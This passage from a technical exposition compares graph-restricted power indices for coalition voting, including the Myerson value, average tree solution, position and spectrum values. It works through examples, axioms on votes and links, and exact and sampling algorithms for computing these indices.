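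*The average tree solution for cycle-free graph games* (Herings, van der Laan and Talman, 2008) proposes an index that always lies in the core of a voting game when the graph has no cycles and some connected coalition wins. Each party serves in turn as the root. Cooperation starts at the parties farthest from the root and moves towards it, with each party joining the groups behind it. The party that turns losing groups into a winning one is pivotal. The average tree solution gives each party the share of roots for which it is pivotal.

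If A is the root of the three-party line, C comes first and B then completes a majority. If C is the root, A comes first and B does the same. If B is the root, A and C are separate losing groups until B joins them. B is pivotal in all three cases, so its value is 1 and the values of A and C are 0.

The average tree solution replaces Myerson's fairness with component fairness. When a link disappears, its component splits in two, and the average loss per member must be the same in both parts. Herings and colleagues argue that everyone in both groups cooperates, so the gains should not depend only on the two parties that form the link. Component fairness and component efficiency together give exactly one independent equation for each party. These equations involve only what the two separated groups could win, so they can be solved without computing individual payoffs on smaller graphs, which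 the Myerson value requires.

The result resembles the median voter theorem. If voters prefer policies closer to their own position on a left-right scale, the median voter's favourite policy beats any other in a majority vote. The comparison works better for policy than for cabinet posts. A government of A and B may adopt B's policies and still give A half the ministries. A would get nothing only if B could make A and C compete until one agreed to join for almost no reward.

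With higher quotas, several parties can have a veto, and indices in the core may still disagree. For example, if five equal parties are on a line and four votes are needed, the second, third and fourth parties have vetoes.

| Index | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two end-to-end orders | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Average tree solution | 0 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 0 |
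| τ-index | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Myerson value | 1/20 | 6/20 | 6/20 | 6/20 | 1/20 |

The first rule lets parties join only from left to right or from right to left, so it gives the third party nothing even though no majority can form without it. The average tree solution, called the hierarchical index when the graph is a line, gives the third party a share because that party is pivotal when it is the root. The τ-index divides the prize equally among the veto parties. The Myerson value lies outside the core because it gives the two end parties 1/20 each.

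### Majorities that grow from neighbour to neighbour

Álvarez-Mozos and colleagues show that the spectrum value, under which a party never joins two separate groups, moves power away from the centre. With seven equal parties and simple majority voting, the parties' values from left to right are 1/16, 3/16, 3/16, 2/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 1/16, so the central party has less power than the moderates on either side.

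Under unanimity, the last party to join must be at one end of the line, so the two end parties get 1/2 each and the others get nothing. Álvarez-Mozos and colleagues find this plausible because the most extreme parties usually have the strongest veto. That may be true of a government that starts in the centre and adds partners outwards. But under unanimity the central parties can block a decision just as well, and they get nothing only because the index excludes every order in which they join last.

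Their study of the 1981 Israeli election shows how far the indices can diverge. They placed the ten parties on a line from left to right, mainly by position on the Arab-Israeli conflict. A majority required 61 of the 120 seats. Telem and the five parties to its left had 60, and so did Likud and the three parties to its right. Every connected majority therefore needed both Telem and Likud.

| Party, from left to right | Seats | Shapley-Shubik index | Spectrum value | Myerson value | Average tree solution |
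|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadash, Ratz and Shinui together | 7 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Labour | 47 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Agudah | 4 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Telem | 2 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Likud | 48 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| National Religious Party | 6 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Tami | 3 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Tehiya | 3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0 |

Telem had two seats, yet its Myerson value equals Likud's, and its average tree solution value is well above Likud's. This is because only Telem connects Agudah to Likud on the line, even though Agudah, Likud, the National Religious Party and Tami had exactly 61 seats without it. Álvarez-Mozos and colleagues themselves say that ultra-Orthodox parties such as Agudah were willing to join either side, which suggests that Agudah and Likud should have a direct link. With that link, Telem's Myerson value falls from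 19/60 to 2/60 and Likud's rises from 19/60 to 25/60. The spectrum value avoids the implausible result for Telem because it gives so little credit for connecting other parties.

However, it has its own problems. For the 1984 election, it gives 7 per cent of the power to Hadash, near the left end of the line, and almost 2 per cent to Kach at the right end. Álvarez-Mozos and colleagues disregard both figures because governments that depended on these parties were not politically feasible. If so, excluding those governments before calculating the values would have been more consistent.

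### The indices side by side

The first and third columns of values are for equal parties under simple majority voting. Napel and colleagues calculated all of these except the spectrum values. The middle column shows values, in twenty-fourths, for the earlier example [51; 30, 15, 20, 35] on the line A–B–C–D.

| Index | Three parties | Four-party example | Five parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myerson value | 0.17, 0.67, 0.17 | 2, 2, 14, 6 | 0.08, 0.17, 0.50, 0.17, 0.08 |
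| Restricted Banzhaf index | 0.25, 0.75, 0.25 | 3, 3, 15, 9 | 0.13, 0.25, 0.50, 0.25, 0.13 |
| Position value | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 2, 4, 10, 8 | 0.08, 0.25, 0.33, 0.25, 0.08 |
| Average tree solution | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 24, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Spectrum value | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 6, 0, 9, 9 | 0.13, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.13 |

It may seem odd that the position value, which rewards the centre of a star, gives the middle party on a line less than the Myerson value does. To see why, write the three-party restricted game as a sum. Count 1 for every coalition that contains A and B, and 1 for every coalition that contains B and C. The coalition ABC then counts twice, so subtract 1 for it. Herings and colleagues show that, on a graph without cycles, three of the indices differ only in how they divide these terms:

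- The Myerson value divides each term equally among the members of the coalition.
- The position value divides it in proportion to the number of links each member has within the coalition.
- The average tree solution divides it in proportion to the number of parties each member represents, which are the member itself and any parties outside the coalition that connect to it through that member.

| Term | Myerson value | Position value | Average tree solution |
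|---|---|---|---|
| AB, plus 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 |
| BC, plus 1 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 |
| ABC, minus 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Total | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0, 1, 0 |

Under the position value, B's second link gives it a larger share of the ABC term, which lowers B's value here because that term is negative. In a star under unanimity, the only term is positive, so having more links raises a player's value.

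Raising the quota can also increase a mediator's power according to one index and reduce it according to others. Napel and colleagues consider seven equal parties, made up of two groups of three and a mediator. The parties within each group are all linked to one another, and the mediator is linked to one member of each group. With a quota of four votes, the mediator can form a majority with either group. Its Myerson value is 0.42, its position value 0.27 and its average tree solution 1. With a quota of five, the mediator's two neighbours also become indispensable. The mediator's Myerson value falls to 0.30 and its average tree solution to 0.14, but its position value rises to 0.43 because every majority now needs both of its links.

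### Does the Myerson value overpay intermediaries?

In [2; 1, 0, 1] on a line, the middle party has no votes but gets a Myerson value of 1/3, the same as each outer party. Alarcón, Gallardo and Jiménez-Losada (2024), in *A new family of solutions for graph-restricted cooperative games*, consider this out of place in almost any realistic setting, because the outer players produce everything and the middle player only passes messages between them. They say that every rule in the literature gives an indispensable intermediary at least as much as the players it connects. The spectrum value instead gives the three parties 1/2, 0 and 1/2.

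One remedy is to let each player do nothing, only pass messages, or both pass messages and contribute. Passing messages has a weight r between 0 and 1, and contributing has a weight of 1. In the example, the middle party has weight r and each outer party has weight 1, and the prize is divided in proportion to these weights. With r = 1/10, the middle party gets 1/21 and the outer parties get 10/21 each. With r = 1 the rule gives the Myerson value, and with r = 0 on a connected graph it gives the Shapley-Shubik index.

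The middle party in [51; 40, 20, 40] has votes of its own, so a low r takes away only what it earns by connecting A and C. Its value is

1/3 + r/(2 + r),

which gives 2/3 for r = 1 and 16/42, or about 0.38, for r = 1/10. A and C then have 13/42 each.

This makes sense for a telephone network, where the intermediary only has to forward a call. It makes less sense for a parliament in which A and C refuse to govern without B. B then has to join the government and support its programme, and its refusal would stop the other two just as a refusal by A or C would. The objection is stronger if B only hosts the talks and stays out of the government. But choosing a particular r would then require evidence that neither seat numbers nor party programmes provide.

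### Why more votes need not mean more power

Without a graph, researchers commonly require that a party with more votes never has less power. This requirement is no longer sensible when coalitions must be connected. On the three-party line, B has half as many seats as A but can govern with either neighbour. An index that always ranked A above B would leave out the effect of the links, which it is meant to measure.

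Napel and colleagues therefore compare votes only when the parties' positions are equally good. Their local test applies to two parties that would be interchangeable if they had the same number of votes. Relabeling the parties so that these two swap places would then leave the votes and links unchanged. Of two such parties, the one with more votes must have at least as much power. The test applies to A and C on the three-party line, but not to A and B.

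The global test compares one party's power before and after a change in votes, with the same quota and links. If the party gains votes, no other party gains any, and the total does not fall, the party's power must not fall either. An index that passes this test and treats interchangeable parties equally also passes the local test, because one can move votes from the stronger party to the weaker one until they are equal.

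The Myerson value and the restricted Banzhaf index pass both tests. When the favoured party i joins any coalition, the connected group containing i has at least as many votes as before the change, since i gained at least as much as the others lost. The groups without i have no more votes than before. Every pivotal move of i therefore remains pivotal, and i may gain new ones. The argument works for any index that weights pivotal moves only by the size of the coalition. It also works for the average tree solution when applied to one root at a time.

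The position value fails even the local test. In the counterexample of Napel and colleagues, eleven parties stand on a line and play [3; 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1]. Party 2 has one vote and party 10 has none, but their positions on the line are mirror images. Party 6, in the middle, needs one more vote to reach the quota of 3. It can get this vote from party 2 on the left, which takes four links, or from party 11 on the right, which takes five.

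In 5/9 of all orders, the four links on the left complete a majority before the five on the right do, so each left link has an index of 5/36 and each right link has 4/45. Party 2 has only one useful link, because its extra vote makes the link to party 1 unnecessary, and it gets half of that link's index, or 5/72 (about 0.069). Party 10 gets half the index of each of its two useful links, for a total of 4/45 (about 0.089). Party 2 therefore has a lower index than party 10 despite its extra vote.

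Few parliaments look like this, and the reversal requires at least nine parties in a line of this pattern. The cause is more general, though. A party's own votes can make one of its links redundant, and the party then loses the credit for that link under the position value.

### Partners and rivals

Two parties with the same power may need each other or compete for the same partner. González-Ortega, Molina and Tejada (2026), in *Myerson Interaction Index*, measure this for pairs and larger groups in the restricted game. For parties i and j, they take each coalition T of the other parties and calculate

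v/g(T with i and j) − v/g(T with i) − v/g(T with j) + v/g(T).

The result is positive if the two parties add more together than they do separately, and negative if one makes the other less useful. The index is a weighted average of these results. For a single party, the general formula gives the Myerson value.

On the three-party line, the interaction is 1/2 for A and B, 1/2 for B and C, and −1/2 for A and C, because A and C compete for B. Without the graph, it is zero for every pair. In the four-party example, the interaction of A and D changes from 1/6 without the graph to −1/3 on the line. A and D can form a majority together when any coalition is possible, but on the line they compete for C's support. González-Ortega and colleagues call such differences network-induced interaction.

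Their index also extends Myerson's fairness condition. When i and j lose their link, i's interaction with any group of other parties must change by the same amount as j's interaction with that group. The index could help a party looking for allies, but it averages over possible coalitions and does not predict which one will form.

### Matching the index to the purpose

The Myerson value is the best-supported index for estimating how parties might share ministries or a budget before a government forms. Its values add up to 1 whenever a connected majority exists, it passes both weight tests, and it gives some value to partners that could be replaced. The average tree solution is a better description if the middle party can play its possible partners off against each other without limit. It is less suitable for graphs with cycles, where gaining a link can reduce a party's value.

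The restricted Banzhaf index is better for measuring how often a party's decision would change the outcome. It should then stay unscaled, especially when comparing quotas, because scaling can hide a drop in every party's influence.

Each link's Shapley-Shubik index is more informative for studying the links themselves. Calculating it is the first step of the position value, before the index is divided between the parties. In the four-party example, the link between C and D has an index of 4/6 and the other two links have 1/6 each, so someone trying to keep that parliament governable should worry most about a quarrel between C and D.

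The spectrum value fits a government that grows by adding one ideological neighbour at a time, as long as the order of the parties is not in dispute. It would be a poor measure of how much a party gains by bringing two separate groups together.

To isolate the effect of the graph, an analyst should use the same formula with and without it. The Myerson value should therefore be compared with the Shapley-Shubik index, and the restricted Banzhaf index with the ordinary Banzhaf index.

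## Computing the value for many voters

The worked examples so far have at most eleven parties. Each additional party doubles the number of coalitions, so a computer that checks a billion coalitions per second needs about one second for 30 parties, 13 days for 50 and more than 36 years for 60. Few parliaments have that many parties, but councils of governments, shareholders' meetings and parliaments whose members vote individually can have as many voters.

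Some of this work can be avoided. Palestini (2005), in *Reformulation of Some Power Indices in Weighted Voting Games*, counts 336 checks for the scaled Banzhaf index of six players when the coalitions are tested again for each player, and 212 with a formula that needs only the number of winning coalitions of each size. Testing each coalition once and storing the result takes at most 64 checks, but that maximum still doubles with each added player.

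### Counting only connected coalitions

A graph with few links allows a much larger reduction in computation, because most coalitions are then disconnected. Suppose the parties join in random order and party i has just arrived. Let K be the component that now contains i, k the number of parties in K, and m the number of parties outside K that are linked to at least one member of K.

The other k − 1 members of K must arrive before i, and the m outside neighbours must arrive after i, since any that came earlier would belong to the component. The remaining parties have no link to K and can arrive at any time, so only the order of the k + m members and neighbours matters. Of their (k + m)! possible orders, (k − 1)! m! put the other members first, then i, then the neighbours.

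Party i is pivotal if K wins and all the components into which K splits without i lose. With a quota above half, no other component can have won already. Therefore

Myerson value of i = sum of (k − 1)! m!/(k + m)!

over all connected winning coalitions K that contain i and whose components without i all lose.

In the four-party example, [51; 30, 15, 20, 35] on the line A–B–C–D, only four connected coalitions win.

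| Coalition K | Seats | k | m | Weight | Parties that K needs to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD | 55 | 2 | 1 | 1/6 | C, D |
| ABC | 65 | 3 | 1 | 1/12 | A, B, C |
| BCD | 70 | 3 | 1 | 1/12 | C, D |
| ABCD | 100 | 4 | 0 | 1/4 | C |

C's value is 1/6 + 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/4 = 7/12, which equals the 14/24 found earlier. The earlier calculation listed five losing coalitions for C, including D and AD. When C joins either of these, its component is CD, because A has no link to C or D, so the new formula covers both with a single term.

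*Algorithms for the Shapley and Myerson Values in Graph-restricted Games* (Skibski, Michalak and colleagues, 2014) derives these weights for games of any kind. Its formula for i's value adds (k − 1)! m!/(k + m)! times the worth of each connected coalition that contains i, and subtracts k!(m − 1)!/(k + m)! times the worth of each connected coalition that has i as an outside neighbour. In the example, CD, BCD and ABCD together add 1/2 to D's value, and ABC, which wins without D, subtracts 1/4, so D's value is 1/4.

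Their program finds the connected coalitions by following links. It starts with one party and splits the search into two branches whenever it reaches a new one. One branch adds the new party to the coalition, and the other permanently excludes it. The search finds each connected coalition exactly once. The excluded parties with a link to the coalition are its outside neighbours, so the program gets m with little extra computation. The number of steps is at most proportional to the number of connected coalitions times the number of links.

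On random networks with 30 nodes, this search took 67 seconds on average, compared with 161 seconds for the best earlier method. Skibski and colleagues also studied a network of 36 people linked to the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center. Only 0.6 per cent of its roughly 69 billion coalitions are connected, but that is still about 400 million.

### Voters on a line

On a line, a connected coalition is an interval, an unbroken run of neighbours. A line of n voters has n(n + 1)/2 intervals, and the voter in position p belongs to p(n − p + 1) of them, at most (n + 1)²/4. For each interval containing the voter, a program checks that the interval has enough votes to win and that neither the part to the voter's left nor the part to the right does. With running totals of the votes, each check takes a few subtractions.

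The weights are also simple, because an interval has at most two outside neighbours:

- 1/k if the interval covers the whole line
- 1/(k(k + 1)) if it touches one end
- 2/(k(k + 1)(k + 2)) if it touches neither end

Under simple majority voting, the middle party of five equal parties is pivotal in three intervals of three parties, two of four and one of five. The weights of these six intervals add up to 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/30 + 1/20 + 1/20 + 1/5 = 1/2, the value Napel and colleagues found.

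With 100 voters on a line, there are 5,050 intervals, compared with about 10^30 coalitions in total. Calculating every voter's value takes 171,700 checks. The size of the votes doesn't affect the number of checks, so a line is easier to handle than a game without a graph. In their review, Tarkowski and colleagues credit Edith Elkind with identifying, in 2014, the other kinds of graph that have few enough connected coalitions for the same approach to stay fast.

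### Why a star is harder

A line is a tree, meaning a connected graph without cycles, but the computation is not this easy for every tree. In a star, the central party forms a connected coalition with any selection of the others. A star with 30 parties therefore has 2^29, or about 537 million, connected coalitions that contain the centre. Leaving out the disconnected coalitions only reduces the total by about half.

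Suppose that the centre has no votes and that no outer party has a majority alone. An outer party with w votes is pivotal when it joins a coalition that contains the centre and in which the other outer parties have at least q − w votes but fewer than q. Computing its value requires counting, for each size, the groups of other outer parties whose total votes fall in this range. The ordinary Shapley-Shubik index of the outer parties requires the same counts, so the graph doesn't make the computation easier, even though it rules out many coalitions.

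### What makes the counting hard

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm fast if its number of steps is at most a polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³. The class NP contains yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. "Is this party ever pivotal?" is one of them, because given a suitable coalition, a computer can confirm that the party is pivotal by adding up votes. Finding such a coalition may take much longer.

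The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the corresponding counting problems, such as "For how many coalitions is this party pivotal?" The #P-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast algorithm for any of them would also solve every NP problem quickly, so P would equal NP. Benati and Vittucci Marzetti note that counting a party's pivotal moves is #P-complete even without a graph.

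This does not rule out useful algorithms, because the difficulty may come only from large numbers. A quota of one million has seven digits, but an algorithm with one step for every possible vote total needs a million steps, and adding a digit makes it ten times slower. Such an algorithm is pseudo-polynomial, meaning its number of steps is polynomial in the number of voters and the size of their votes, but not in the number of digits. It works well when the votes are parliamentary seats but may be too slow when they are shares in a large company.

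A counting problem is weakly #P-complete if it is #P-complete but has a pseudo-polynomial algorithm. It is strongly #P-complete if it stays #P-complete even when all its numbers are small. Benati, Rizzi and Tovey (2015), in *The complexity of power indexes with graph restricted coalitions*, prove that computing the Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices is strongly #P-complete on general graphs. For trees, they prove that the problem is weakly #P-complete and give pseudo-polynomial algorithms.

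The graph can therefore make the calculation easier or harder than for the ordinary Shapley-Shubik index. It is easier on a line, for example. Small numbers of votes don't make the calculation easier on a general graph, because the links can connect voters in too many ways.

### Counting by votes

Pseudo-polynomial algorithms rely on dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by combining stored answers to smaller ones. The program counts how many coalitions have a given size and a given number of votes, instead of listing each coalition. When it adds a voter with w votes to the table, every group of s voters with t votes also produces a group of s + 1 voters with t + w votes. *A Survey of Algorithms for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games*, by Matsui and Matsui, discusses this and other methods for games without a graph.

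A generating function is a polynomial whose coefficients hold the same counts. Each voter contributes a factor 1 + yx^w, in which 1 stands for leaving the voter out and yx^w for including one more member with w votes. For party D in the four-party example without the graph, the factors of A, B and C give

(1 + yx^30)(1 + yx^15)(1 + yx^20) = 1 + y(x^15 + x^20 + x^30) + y²(x^35 + x^45 + x^50) + y³x^65.

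D has 35 seats, so it is pivotal when the other members of the coalition have between 16 and 50. Two terms with y and three with y² are in this range. Each has a weight of 2/24, so D's Shapley-Shubik index is 10/24, as before.

*Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (Kakimura and Terai, 2025) gives an algorithm for games without a graph. It computes the Shapley-Shubik indices of all n voters in O(nq log q) time, where q is the quota, which means that the number of steps is at most a constant times nq log q. The algorithm multiplies all the voters' factors together once, using a fast method for multiplying polynomials, and then divides out one voter's factor at a time. The best earlier algorithm took O(n²q) time. With 1,000 shareholders and a quota of a million votes, n²q is about 50 times nq log q, although the constants also affect the actual running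 times.

The graph requires a third variable, z, which counts outside neighbours. To find C's value on the four-party line, treat C as the root of a tree with two branches, one containing B and A and the other containing D. Each branch either stays out, which adds one outside neighbour, or joins with a connected group that includes the party next to C:

- D's branch gives z + yx^35.
- B's branch gives z + yx^15(z + yx^30), where the inner brackets show the same choice for A.

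Multiplying these two expressions by C's own yx^20 gives

yz²x^20 + y²z²x^35 + y²zx^55 + y³zx^65 + y³zx^70 + y⁴x^100.

Each of the six terms represents one connected coalition that contains C. The exponents of x, y and z are the numbers of seats, members and outside neighbours the coalition has. The last four coalitions have at least 51 seats, and their weights in the table are 1/6, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4.

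The same method works for any tree if the program also deletes every term that already has q votes or more before multiplying the branches together. This is necessary because the root cannot be pivotal if one of its branches has won without it. Each remaining polynomial has at most about n²q terms, however many coalitions they represent. In a star with 29 equal outer parties, for example, a single term represents all of the about 20 million groups of ten outer parties.

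In *Generating Functions for Computing the Myerson Value*, Fernández, Algaba and colleagues (2002) made early use of generating functions for weighted voting games on graphs. They describe their algorithms as polynomial-time, presumably meaning polynomial in the values of the voting weights, given later hardness results.

### Graphs that are almost trees

Many political graphs contain a few cycles but otherwise look like trees. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. To find it, one covers the graph with overlapping groups of parties and arranges the groups in a tree. Any two linked parties must appear together in at least one group, and the groups containing any given party must form a connected part of this tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, in the arrangement that makes that size as small as possible. It is 1 for a tree, 2 for a cycle and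 n − 1 if all n parties are linked to one another.

The Greek graph of 2012 has a treewidth of 2. Four groups cover all of it except Golden Dawn, which has no links: KKE–SYRIZA, ANEL–SYRIZA, SYRIZA–DIMAR and DIMAR–PASOK–ND. The first two groups connect to the third, and the third connects to the fourth.

Dynamic programming works inwards from the outer groups. After dealing with KKE and ANEL, the program will meet no more of their links, so it can forget who they are and keep only totals. If SYRIZA is in the coalition, there are four possibilities with the June seats:

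| SYRIZA's side of the coalition | Seats | Members | Outside neighbours so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYRIZA alone | 71 | 1 | 2 |
| with KKE | 83 | 2 | 1 |
| with ANEL | 91 | 2 | 1 |
| with both | 103 | 3 | 0 |

If KKE and ANEL had the same number of seats, the two middle rows would merge into one row with a count of two. This merging keeps the tables short when there are many voters. When a graph has cycles, the program must also record which parties in the current group are already connected through parties it has processed. The number of these records grows very quickly with the size of the group, so the method needs a small treewidth.

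*A Pseudo-Polynomial Algorithm for Computing Power Indices in Graph-Restricted Weighted Voting Games* (Skibski, Michalak and colleagues, 2015) presents a dynamic programming algorithm that runs in pseudo-polynomial time when the graph's treewidth stays below a fixed limit. Skibski reports in *Autoreferat*, a summary of his research, that a later version also covers signed graphs, in which some parties refuse to work together. In *Efficiently Computing the Shapley Value of Connectivity Games in Low-Treewidth Graphs*, van der Zanden, Bodlaender and Hamers (2022) used treewidth for a related class of games and ran their program on real covert networks and several larger benchmark graphs.

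Line-clique graphs can have a large treewidth, because all the voters at the same position on the line are linked to one another. A pseudo-polynomial algorithm can still compute the Myerson value on these graphs. A connected coalition occupies consecutive positions, so the algorithm only has to keep track of the coalition's left end, right end, votes and size.

Benati and Vittucci Marzetti show that their algorithm for the Shapley-Shubik index takes O(m³W²n²) time, where m is now the number of occupied positions, W the total number of votes and n the number of voters. The slowest step is for voters who connect a group on the left with a group on the right. The factor m³ comes from the voter's position and the outer ends of the two groups, and W² and n² come from the ways of dividing votes and members between the two sides. Their connected-coalition Banzhaf index takes only O(nW²) time to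 compute, because it doesn't depend on coalition size and leaves out disconnected coalitions.

These bounds show how the work grows, but they don't reliably show which method is faster for a particular council. With 27 governments, 345 votes and ten positions, m³W²n² is about 87 billion, but there are only 134 million coalitions to list. Benati and Vittucci Marzetti nevertheless found their programs very fast in practice.

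### Sampling random orders

For a large graph with many cycles, the practical alternative is to estimate the value from random orders. If the graph connects some majority, each order has exactly one pivotal party, so a single order provides information about all the parties. The program adds parties one by one, merges the components that each new party connects, and keeps a vote total for every component. It stops when a component reaches the quota. The estimate for each party is the share of orders in which it was pivotal.

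Tarkowski, Matejczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Monte Carlo Techniques for Approximating the Myerson Value*, use an inequality by Wassily Hoeffding to find how large the sample must be. A party's contribution in a voting game is always 0 or 1. The estimate therefore differs from the true value by ε or more with a probability of at most δ if the number of orders N satisfies

N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

Keeping the error below 0.01 with 95 per cent probability requires 18,445 orders, however many voters there are. Guaranteeing this for 100 parties at once, by replacing δ with δ/100, raises the number to 41,471. Making the error ten times smaller requires 100 times as many orders.

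Tarkowski and colleagues also give much smaller sample sizes, which contain a cube root, but they get these by dividing by the number of samples twice. Under the same conditions, these sizes would imply that 27 orders are enough. With 27 orders, every estimate is a multiple of 1/27, and the multiples closest to 1/2 are about 0.481 and 0.519, so the estimate for a party with a value of 1/2 could never be within 0.01 of the truth.

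They compare three methods:

- The first samples a coalition size and then a coalition of that size, which has the same effect as sampling orders.
- The second is a hybrid that calculates the contributions to very small and very large coalitions exactly and samples the rest.
- The third draws coalitions at random, discards the disconnected ones and applies the connected-coalition weights to the others.

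In the tests, the hybrid was the most accurate and the third method the least, even when they had the same running time. Each sample in the third method takes little computation, but the method multiplies the results by almost 2^n, which magnifies chance differences. The tests used networks with only 15 nodes so that the estimates could be compared with exact values, and none of the games was a voting game.

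The exact part of the hybrid is simple for voting because the first party to arrive is pivotal only if it has a majority alone. The last party is pivotal only if it is a veto party in the restricted game, in which case arriving last contributes exactly 1/n to its value. Computing only these two positions exactly multiplies the required sample size by ((n − 2)/n)², which reduces the number of sampled orders by a quarter with 15 parties but by only 4 per cent with 100.

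Sampling is least informative about weak parties. A party with a value of 0.0001 has a 37 per cent chance of never being pivotal in 10,000 random orders, and it then looks like a null party. Kakimura and Terai mention a proof that no fast algorithm can approximate every Shapley-Shubik index within a constant factor unless P = NP. The same is true of the Myerson value, since it equals the Shapley-Shubik index when all parties are linked to one another. Hoeffding's inequality is consistent with this because it bounds the absolute error, which may be many times larger than a very small value.

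### Choosing a method

| Number of voters | Graph | Votes | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to about 25 | any | any | list all coalitions |
| up to thousands | line | any | check the intervals |
| more than 25 | few connected coalitions | any | search for connected coalitions |
| dozens or hundreds | tree or small treewidth | small whole numbers | dynamic programming |
| dozens | line-clique | small whole numbers | dynamic programming over positions |
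| hundreds or thousands | every pair linked | small whole numbers | generating functions without a graph |
| more than 25 | any other | any | sample random orders |

Listing all coalitions works for any voting rule, so it is worth considering even when a more sophisticated method exists. After the Treaty of Nice, for example, the Council of the European Union required 255 of 345 votes, a majority of the governments and 62 per cent of the population. A program that lists coalitions needs only two more checks per coalition to handle the last two conditions, whereas dynamic programming would need a larger table.

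When votes are large, dividing them by a common factor can make dynamic programming much faster. The four-party example can be rewritten as [11; 6, 3, 4, 7], which reduces the quota from 51 to 11. Rounding is riskier because it can change which coalitions win. Rounding the seats to the nearest ten, with halves rounded up, gives [6; 3, 2, 2, 4], in which B and D together have a majority that they lack in the original game. This would change the Shapley-Shubik index but not the Myerson value on the line, where B and D are not connected.

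In most political applications, a sampling error of 0.01 matters less than doubt about which links exist. Adding ANEL's two disputed links to the Greek graph lowered DIMAR's May value from 27/60 to 9/60, a difference of 0.30. Someone with limited computing time will therefore usually learn more from 20,000 random orders on each of several plausible graphs than from an exact result for one of them. Using the same random orders for every graph makes the comparison more precise because much of the chance variation cancels out.

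## What happens when links are added or removed

The simplest way to test how much a result depends on the graph is to add or remove one link at a time and recalculate. A parliament with n parties has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four parties require six recalculations and ten parties require 45.

### Changing one link of the four-party line

Suppose that B and D in [51; 30, 15, 20, 35] also become able to cooperate directly:

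```
A (30) ——— B (15) ——— C (20)
               \       /
                D (35)
```

The new link changes the result for only one coalition, ABD, which has 80 seats and now wins because it is connected. AD remains disconnected, and B and D together have 50 seats, one short of the quota. When a coalition of three starts winning, each member gains 2/24 and the outsider loses 6/24. The values of A, B, C and D, in 24ths, therefore change from 2, 2, 14 and 6 to 4, 4, 8 and 8.

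B and D gain the same amount, as fairness requires. C loses its veto because D can now reach A through B. A forms no new link but gains as much as B and D, because they need one more seat and A can provide it.

The table shows what each possible change to the line does.

| Change to the line | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 2 | 14 | 6 |
| cut A–B | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| cut B–C | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
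| cut C–D | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| add A–C | 2 | 2 | 14 | 6 |
| add A–D | 6 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| add B–D | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

C still has more than half of the power after only one of the six changes, the change to the link between A and C. The weaker claim that no party has more power than C holds after every change except the one to the link between A and D. An analyst could therefore defend the weaker claim by showing that A and D would never govern as a pair, without settling whether the other pairs are linked.

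### Three tests for links

Napel and colleagues propose three tests of whether an index responds sensibly to links, to go with their two tests for votes.

- **Comparing two parties.** Suppose that two parties would be interchangeable if one of them gave up some of its links. The party with the extra links must have at least as much power as the other.
- **Gaining links.** If a party gains links and no other links change, its power must not fall. This is the property that Myerson called stability.
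- **Losses elsewhere.** Suppose that some links disappear, but every connected coalition containing a certain party stays connected. That party's power must not fall, because only the others have lost opportunities.

Removing B–D from the graph above illustrates the third test. C belongs to the same connected coalitions with or without that link, and removing it raises C's value from 8/24 to 14/24.

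The Myerson value and the restricted Banzhaf index both pass all three tests. For the Myerson value, the earlier argument for stability covers the second test. In the third test, the connected group that forms when the party joins a coalition stays the same, but the group's other members may be less well connected without the party. This can only make the party more necessary. A similar comparison between the two parties proves the result for the first test.

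The position value, which assigns power to links and then divides each link's share between the parties it joins, fails all three. In the earlier star of five parties under unanimity, it gives the centre 1/2 and each outer party 1/8. If two outer parties form a link, their values each fall to 1/10. Any two of the three links in the new triangle are enough to connect its members, so no single one of them is essential, while the links to the other two outer parties remain indispensable. Those two parties rise to 7/40 each, although their own links have not changed.

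The average tree solution, which lets each party in turn serve as the root of a hierarchy, also fails all three. In an example from Napel and colleagues, four parties form a ring under unanimity, and each has a value of 1/4. Adding a link between two opposite parties lowers their values to 3/14 each and raises the other two to 4/14 each. Under unanimity, the root is always pivotal, so a party's value is the share of permitted hierarchies it heads. A hierarchy is not permitted if a link joins two branches below the same party. With the new link, each of the two parties it connects can head three hierarchies, and each of the others can head four.

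Another possible requirement is that a new link never harms anyone. None of the indices that Napel and colleagues consider meets it. If an index's values always add up to 1, any gain for one player is a loss for another, so the index could meet the requirement only by ignoring every link added after a majority is connected.

### Parties that choose their links

A party that gains from one link may lose more from another that follows it, so the second test does not imply that parties should accept every link offered to them. If they did, the graph would become complete and the Myerson value would equal the Shapley-Shubik index.

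Aumann and Myerson (2003), in *Endogenous Formation of Links Between Players and of Coalitions*, a chapter first published in 1988, model link formation as a game. Pairs of players get the chance to form a link one pair at a time, in a fixed order, and both players must agree. Links are permanent and visible to everyone. After each new link, all pairs that are still unlinked get another chance. The game ends when they have all declined, and each player then receives its Myerson value on the final graph.

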